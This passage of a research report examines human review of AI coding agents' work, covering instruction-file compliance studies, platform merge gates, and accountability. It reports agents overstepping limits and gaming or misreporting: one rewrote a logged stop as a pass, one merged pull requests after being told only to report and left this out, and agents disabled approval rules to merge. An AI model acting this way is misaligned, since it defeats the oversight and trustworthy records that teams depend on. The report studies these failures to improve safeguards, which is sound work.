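Agarwal and colleagues concluded that counts like these could not explain what was happening, so they studied what practitioners had written about it. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the ideas in a sample of 3,100, and identified, mostly by hand, the causes and effects the writers proposed. The table lists five of the proposed causes with the most relevant evidence from other studies.

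| Proposed cause | How it might weaken review | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More code per reviewer | Reviewers skim to get through the queue | Silent approvals per reviewer doubled along with the load (He and colleagues) |
| Fatigue | People who review all day become less willing to do it well | 59% find reviewing code they did not write very or extremely demanding (Wu and colleagues) |
| Polished code | Tidy code seems safe, so reviewers relax | 51% struggle to spot problems in plausible-looking code (Wu and colleagues) |
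| Missing reasons | Nobody can say why the code works as it does, so the reviewer has to guess | Discussions of agents' code take more rounds (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Loss of skill | People who write less code become worse at judging it | None in these studies |

The matches are loose, since longer discussions might mean that reviewers can't work out what the code is for, or that they distrust it and read it more closely. Some practitioners say they read agents' code with extra suspicion, and Agarwal and colleagues expect this suspicion to make reviews slower but better.

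If the last cause is real, the problem could get worse over time. Reviewers who skim learn less about the code, so they are less able to judge the next change, and they have no time to catch up as the queue grows. A measure such as this month's revert rate would capture little of this.

The sources show what people believe is happening, but not how often it happens. They include companies that sell AI tools and enthusiastic early users, and AI may have written some of the texts. Agarwal and colleagues present the result as a theory for others to test.

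### A formality, or attention moved to the changes that need it

Human review may have become a formality. People approve more changes without comment, and half of Wu and colleagues' respondents admit to approving code they don't fully understand. Alternatively, reviewers may have stopped spending time on routine changes to concentrate on risky ones, as advocates of working on the loop recommend.

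The company's figures fit both. This table uses invented figures to divide its pull requests into risky and routine ones. Both later columns total 65 commented reviews among 310 pull requests.

| Invented split of commented reviews | Before | Later, if attention moved | Later, if review thinned everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky changes | 16 of 20 (80%) | 50 of 62 (81%) | 27 of 62 (44%) |
| Routine changes | 23 of 80 (29%) | 15 of 248 (6%) | 38 of 248 (15%) |
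| All changes | 39 of 100 (39%) | 65 of 310 (21%) | 65 of 310 (21%) |

He et al. do not break down commented reviews by risk, so nobody outside the company can tell whether reviewers shifted their attention to risky changes or reviewed everything less closely. In the first case, risky changes are as well covered as before, while in the second, more than half of them now merge without a written comment.

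There is some evidence elsewhere that teams review some changes more closely than others. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they require additional human review for high-risk changes. Respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they give extra weight to the size of an AI-written change and the expertise of the person who prompted it. The review rate also held steady in AI repositories outside the 42 busiest accounts, which is evidence against a general collapse in review.

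But people don't seem to match their attention to risk, because the freedom they give agents seems to depend little on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much freedom they give agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities explained 2%. For six of the seven types of agent action, developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. These answers concern freedom and permissions rather than code review, so they are indirect evidence, but they suggest that how closely developers check agents' work depends more on habit than on risk.

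People at the company probably give the average change less attention than they used to, since changes are larger and fewer of them get a comment. There is much less evidence that the remaining attention goes to the right changes. Before the growth, reviewers already approved half of the company's pull requests without comment. Some of that review may have been a formality, and if so, losing it would do little harm.

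A company could find out with data that most teams could collect:

- **Risk before review.** A fixed rule could label each change when it arrives, for instance as risky if it touches billing or logins. The company could then fill in the table above with real figures.
- **The origin of failures.** For each serious fault, the team could find the change that caused it and record whether that change had a commented review, a silent approval or neither. This would have to continue for a year or more to catch the slower problems.
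- **Planted faults.** With reviewers' consent, the team could add known faults to some pull requests and block them from merging. If silent approvers catch nearly as many as reviewers who usually comment, silence is not a sign of carelessness.
- **Random assignment.** The team could give a random half of its routine changes a full human review and leave the rest to automated checks. A comparison of later faults would show what the reviews prevented, without the problem that people choose to review the changes that worry them.

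Bodkin and colleagues suggest testing understanding directly through "comprehension audits", in which an independent expert chooses a piece of work at short notice and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. As with Thoughtworks' weekly random readings, a small sample mainly reveals common problems. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Nobody has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues designed it for companies that build advanced AI, but a smaller team could ask reviewers to explain a few of last week's silent approvals.

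## What repository rules enforce and what they record

Once a team has decided who should check agents' work, it can tell the agent in a prompt or an instruction file, or it can set the code-hosting platform to block a change from merging until the check has taken place. An agent can ignore an instruction such as "never merge without approval", but it can get past a merge gate only if it has the power to switch the gate off.

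### Rules an agent is asked to follow

An instruction file is a text file in the repository, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads at the start of each session. A census of these files, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), found at least one rule in 98.2% of projects' instructions. The most common subject, in 49.7%, was checking work before declaring it done. But according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), the files have no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed them, so a team without other tools may never notice a missed instruction.

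Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how often agents obey these files in real projects. They had a language model turn instructions into small programs that check whether a commit complies, then ran the programs on commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They could test 2,053 instructions this way. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%.

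The split is probably less sharp than it looks, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, where the compliance rate can only be 0% or 100%. In a manual check of 94 of the programs, 27 did not test their instruction correctly. Some were too strict, while others could count a commit as compliant by default, so the true rate may be higher or lower. The method also works only for instructions whose effects are visible in the files. An agent that skips the linter can leave the same files as one that ran it and found nothing, so these figures are little evidence of whether agents follow the rules on checking that half of projects have.

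In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) could test such rules because they recorded the agents at work. They gave four agents 106 issues from 49 open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. When an agent broke a rule, they named the rule in a single message and asked the agent to correct its submission.

| What the project's rule demands | Agents complying unaided | Complying after one message |
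|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 4% to 92% | 90% to 100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17% to 40% | 55% to 97% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | 0% to 33% |
| Don't contribute AI-written work | 0% | 0% to 23% |

Each range runs from the least to the most compliant agent. The agents usually complied when the project asked for one more step, but rarely when it asked them to give up the work or hand it over. The user had asked for a contribution, so complying with the project meant going against the user's request. Each figure is based on 30 runs or fewer, and on about ten for the rule about leaving a step to a person.

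When agents saw the rule to run the tests mattered more than how it was worded. Copying the rule into AGENTS.md barely changed how often agents ran the required checks, but a message after the failure brought the rate to at least 90% for every agent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a similar result for ContextCov, which turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt.

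Agents can also exceed a limit stated in a prompt. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, had agents translate parts of a particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. One agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, with a limit on how many times each could call the model in each phase. In one version the program running the loop enforced the limit, while in the other, which used Claude Code, only the prompt mentioned it. The enforced version stayed within the limit in every phase, but the prompted version often exceeded it, reaching 67 calls instead of 30 in one phase.

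With the model Opus 5, the enforced version was also cheaper, at about $1 per translated file compared with $1.18 and $1.88 in the two prompted runs. With Sonnet 5, the enforced version cost more, at about $2 compared with $1.12 in the only prompted run, probably in part because the agent kept retrying commands that the program had blocked. The versions differed in other ways too, so the costs don't isolate the effect of the limits.

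Abdo and Brom call controls "enforcement by persuasion" when they are instructions that a model may ignore. Almost all the controls in their gated workflow are of this kind. In one round, the coordinating agent logged that an undeclared change required it to stop. Seconds later it ran a script to rewrite that entry as a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the record of the stop survived, but the agent still went on to check the next block of work four minutes later.

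Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes a failure with more direct consequences at Bashi AI, a London start-up where he leads a team of three engineers. In August 2026, he explicitly told a research agent to report and take no action. The agent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third, and did not mention this in its report. That autumn, the team wrote down 45 corrections for its agents. Three had a mechanism to enforce them, seven had a partial one, and the other 35 existed only as text.

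### The gates a platform can impose

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, archived and analysed GitHub's documentation as it stood on 16 August 2026. It describes these gates:

| Gate | What GitHub insists on | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | A set number of approvals before the merge | Off |
| Code-owner review | Approval from a person listed as owner of the changed files | Off |
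| Dismissal of stale approvals | A fresh approval whenever someone adds a commit | Off |
| Required tests | A passing result from a named check | Off |
| Permission to run CI | A click from someone with write access before CI runs on a pull request by GitHub's agent | On, but teams can switch it off |
| Bar on the requester | Approval from someone other than the person who asked GitHub's agent for the change | Applies where the team requires approvals |
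| Bar on the agent | A person to approve and merge the agent's own pull request | On, with no documented switch |

GitHub doesn't state the default for the first four gates. Its documentation explains how to turn them on, so Farrag and Saber inferred that they are off by default. Even when turned on, branch protection rules don't apply to administrators unless the team sets them to.

Stale approvals are a particular problem with automatic merging, which lets GitHub merge a pull request as soon as it has its approvals and passing tests. If a colleague approves the invoice fix while the tests are still running and the agent then adds another commit, GitHub may merge code the colleague never saw. Dismissing the old approval when a new commit is added prevents this. Bashi AI had this rule on, and in less than three weeks it cancelled 106 approvals on 84 pull requests, about a quarter of those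 the team merged. Many of the new commits only brought the branch up to date with the main codebase, and one engineer said that approving again after such an update took "close to zero effort".

The bar on the requester is meant to stop one person from asking an agent for a change and approving it alone when the team's rule was meant to involve two people. But GitHub can apply its bars only if it can detect that an agent is acting. When Claude Code works through a developer's account, as it did at Bashi AI, GitHub treats the agent's pull requests and approvals as the developer's own.

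### Three pull requests under one set of rules

Suppose the invented shop uses GitHub's agent and turns on every gate in the table, with no exemption for administrators. Chen owns the billing code. Dora owns the CI settings, the instruction file and the list of code owners. Maya, a developer, asks the agent for three changes.

The agent's first pull request corrects a delivery time on a help page. Ben, another developer, clicks the button to run CI, and the tests pass. Maya can't approve the change because she asked for it, so Ben approves and merges it. This takes him about twenty seconds, which seems reasonable for one changed number.

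The next pull request contains the invoice fix. Ben's approval isn't enough because Chen owns the billing code, so Chen reads the change and approves it. Maya then notices that the agent left out bank transfers and asks it to add them. The new commit cancels Chen's approval, the tests run again, and Chen has to approve the final version. The rules have ensured that Chen approved exactly what merged and that the tests passed on it, but not that Chen read the final version or that anyone tried pressing the payment button twice.

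For the last change, Maya asks the agent to make CI faster. The instalment tests are the slowest, so the agent edits the CI settings to skip them. The required check is still called "test" and still passes. That satisfies GitHub, which requires a passing result under that name but doesn't verify which tests ran. Without code owners, Ben might approve a pull request titled "Speed up CI", and the next mistake with instalments would get through. Under the shop's rules, Dora has to approve it, and she would probably ask what happened to those tests.

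The list of code owners needs a code owner too. Otherwise, someone could remove Dora from it in an earlier pull request that only Ben approves. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar safeguard for an agent that approves pull requests. If a pull request changes that agent's approval policy, the agent applies the old version of the policy or leaves the decision to a person.

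Dora can protect only the rules that the team stores as files. The setting that requires an approval is on the platform, where an administrator can change it without opening a pull request. At Bashi AI, the agents used Manji's account, which had administrator rights. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during a recorded security emergency, agents lifted the rules for administrators before individual merges and restored them right after. Manji found that every such change in the saved transcripts came from an agent session, but the transcripts would not show changes made by hand on GitHub's website. From 3 October, the two main rules stayed on.

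Gates also protect only the branches a team has listed. Agents at Bashi AI had built a redesign as a chain of eight pull requests, each based on the one before. In October, an agent merged seven of them into one another's working branches in 58 seconds. Six were merged before the tests on their final versions had started. Manji considers this design acceptable because the combined change still needed an approval and a passing test to enter the main codebase, and it got both. But the approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and nobody can tell from the record whether the reviewer looked at them as closely as at the separate parts.

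### Compelled or advised, by a person or by something else

Farrag and Saber's study covers more than GitHub. They archived 121 items, including the documentation of four tools (GitHub's Copilot agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They examined nine workflow events: assigning the task, approving the plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. At each event they asked who may act, who is recorded as acting, who must check, who bears the consequences, and what record remains.

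They first sorted the checks into enforced, advised and absent, but one of Cursor's products did not fit because it requires an approval that an agent gives. They therefore asked separately whether a product refuses to proceed without the check and whether a person performs it.

| | A person performs the check | Something else performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled | **GitHub:** required approvals, the click that starts CI. **Devin:** approval of each hosted deployment. **Claude Code:** a retry by hand after auto mode blocks a merge. **Cursor and Claude Code:** approval of the plan, in plan mode | **Cursor:** an agent's approval below a risk threshold. **GitHub:** required tests |
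| Advised | **All four:** guidance on reviewing changes | **Cursor:** a reviewing agent that looks for bugs. **Devin:** an automatic review of pull requests. **Claude Code:** an agent that responds to failed tests and comments |

A team using Cursor's approving agent writes the approval criteria and sets the highest risk level the agent may accept. The agent rates the risk of each pull request and can approve those at or below that level. It withholds approval if another AI reviewer has reported something a person needs to look at. Cursor states that the agent does not replace a full code review. Unless the repository requires approvals, the agent's approval does not affect whether a change can merge.

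Required tests are in the same cell of the grid, but they apply a rule that someone wrote in advance. Bots have for years approved routine updates to outside software in a similar way, for instance whenever the tests pass. Cursor's agent instead assesses the particular change before approving it. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let its Copilot reviewer approve pull requests too, though this is off by default.

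Claude Code's safeguards against unreviewed merges depend on its mode. Outside auto mode, its documentation only advises people to review changes before merging. In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions and by default blocks it from merging a pull request that no person has approved, approving its own pull request, or turning off CI checks. A person can override the block. Auto mode is the usual starting mode on individual and team plans, but not for enterprise customers. It is also not the usual starting mode in runs without a user present, where a person is least likely to notice a bad merge.

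Devin's maker recommends human review, but Devin's interface also offers merging and automatic merging. Only hosted deployment, which is off for enterprise customers, requires a person's explicit approval.

Of the 18 mechanisms that Farrag and Saber classified in detail, 15 compel a check. But customers can leave 13 of those 15 off, turn them off or get permission to bypass them. Their classification therefore shows what a team could enforce, and two teams using the same tools may enforce very different checks. Farrag and Saber studied documents and did not observe how anyone configures or uses the products.

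Their study is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and later readers refuted five of its original eight claims about what the documentation leaves out. For example, the first coding recorded no merge gate in Claude Code's documentation, but another reader then found the page about auto mode, which contradicted this. The claims about what the documentation does say are better supported, since each one cites an archived page, and an independent second coder agreed with 23 of 25 decisions about who performs a check and whether it is compelled.

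### Why a required click does not show that anyone read the change

GitHub advises people to review an agent's code before they let CI run on it, but it only requires them to click a button, whether or not they have read the code. An approval without a comment also counts whether or not the reviewer has read the code.

At Bashi AI, it is often unclear whether a person was involved. The company was preparing for an audit of how it protects clients' financial documents, and it wanted to show that a second person had approved every change. Excluding a bot's routine updates, all 263 merges into the main codebase from 3 to 16 October had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from Manji's account.

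Manji had set up an agent to review his colleagues' pull requests, confirm that the tests had passed, and approve them through his account. Sometimes the agent was passing on his decision, and sometimes he had left the decision to it. He didn't record which approvals were his own decisions, and GitHub stored the same approval either way. The 71 approvals therefore don't show whether a person looked at the changes. Agents had also helped to write at least 57 of the 71 changes, so an auditor could see two people in the record of a change that agents wrote and approved.

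The other 192 merges had approvals from the two engineers, but one of them told Manji that agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. The other claimed to read more of the code. This is one company's account of itself, with transcripts only from Manji's own computer, so the 27% figure can't show how common the practice is elsewhere. The case does show that a team can fully comply with a two-person rule without being able to tell whether two people were involved.

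GitHub also treats a conditional approval as an ordinary one. In October, the engineer who relied on review agents approved two pull requests on condition that someone first fix a figure that might be wrong. Both merged without the fix. If Chen approved the shop's invoice fix with the comment "but handle bank transfers first", GitHub would likewise allow the merge. To block it, he would have to request changes instead.

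GitHub's audit log records even less. According to Farrag and Saber, its documented fields show that someone submitted a review, but not whether that person approved the change or only commented. The log keeps these entries for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from the published record who had endorsed the change.

That conclusion seems too strong, because GitHub also stores reviews with the pull request. Manji retrieved the reviewer's account, the verdict, the time and the exact version approved from there. His oldest records were only three months old, so his study doesn't show how long such records last. Neither source records what the reviewer examined or whether a person made the decision.

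The log has a field that marks an AI agent as the actor, but it may not identify the agent when the agent uses someone's account. Cursor's approving agents can run under the account of the person who configured them, and Farrag and Saber found no page confirming that GitHub would mark such approvals as coming from an agent.

### Who answers when nobody checked

Providers' terms of service put most of the responsibility for an agent's output on the customer. Farrag and Saber report that Treude read 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that providers consistently give users the rights to the output and make them responsible for its correctness, however much the tool did on its own. This division makes sense for an assistant that suggests a line while the user watches, but it is harder to justify when an agent plans and carries out a large change.

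The terms, the products and the records don't fit together well at either GitHub or Cursor.

| | GitHub | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| What users must do under the terms | Individual users must review, test and validate output before using it | Users are responsible for evaluating suggestions and bear the risk of using them |
| What the product does | An agent writes code and opens pull requests. Since September, a Copilot reviewer can approve them if an administrator allows it | An agent can approve pull requests up to a risk level set by the customer |
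| What the record keeps | The approving account, the time and the version approved | The same GitHub approval, whether a person or the agent formed the judgment |
| What the record leaves out | Whether the user reviewed, tested or validated anything | Whether the user evaluated anything |

GitHub's terms for individuals describe a service that receives "input" and returns "output". Their section on AI never uses the word "agent", although the product opens pull requests and writes commits under its own name. Farrag and Saber found no express duty to check output in three of GitHub's documents for enterprise customers. Such a duty could still come from general law or from Microsoft's product terms, which the researchers did not retrieve. Anthropic includes a duty to check output in both its consumer and its commercial terms. The website terms they found for Devin's maker do not include one.

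Cursor's terms of 13 August 2026 make users "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". Another clause makes users solely responsible for having suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring when they use a feature that runs suggested code without confirmation. Neither clause mentions an agent that approves pull requests. A customer who turns on Cursor's approval agent remains responsible for evaluating the code, even though the agent carries out the evaluation.

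A company that lets an agent approve its code is still responsible for the code, just as a shop owner who hires a bookkeeper is still responsible for the shop's tax return. Farrag and Saber accept this as the ordinary reading of the contract and see no contradiction in Cursor's terms. The customer chose the risk threshold and could have required a person to approve changes. This argument is convincing, at least as far as the contract is concerned. If Cursor's agent approves a change and the shop then bills customers twice, the shop can't expect Cursor to take the blame.

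But the reply doesn't show that anyone carried out the duty, and the contract doesn't specify which employee should have done so. Romanchuk and Bondar call the problem that can follow a "responsibility vacuum", in which a decision is made but nobody involved has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Reviewers may still approve or reject changes, but they no longer base that choice on an understanding of the changes. Farrag and Saber note that this is an argument about how organisations work and isn't supported by data.

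Some of Bashi AI's 71 merges may be examples. When Manji left the decision to an agent, the agent examined the code and acted on his authority, but he may not have read the code himself. Nobody recorded these cases, so we can't count them. An employer that blamed the nearest person when such a merge failed would create what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which someone with little control bears the responsibility for a failure. Holding the requester accountable for a fully automated merge, as many respondents to the LeadDev survey would, could have this effect.

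An employer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who is responsible for which approvals and ensuring that only those people can give them. Manji now recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people approve changes. Separate accounts alone would not be enough, because a GitHub account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. He therefore suggests listing only people as code owners and requiring approval from one of them. Agents could still comment, and could merge once a person has approved, but they could not give the required approval or change the approval settings. He also wants decisions recorded through a channel that no agent can use, since an agent could otherwise write the record.

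This would establish whose decision it was, but the person could still approve the change without reading it. A team could require reviewers to write down what they checked, but Farrag and Saber object that a compulsory record may show compliance rather than judgment. A short note on what the reviewer tried would be more useful than a ticked box, because a colleague can repeat the test. Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. For the invoice fix, Chen could write that he placed a test order, pressed the payment button twice and received one invoice.
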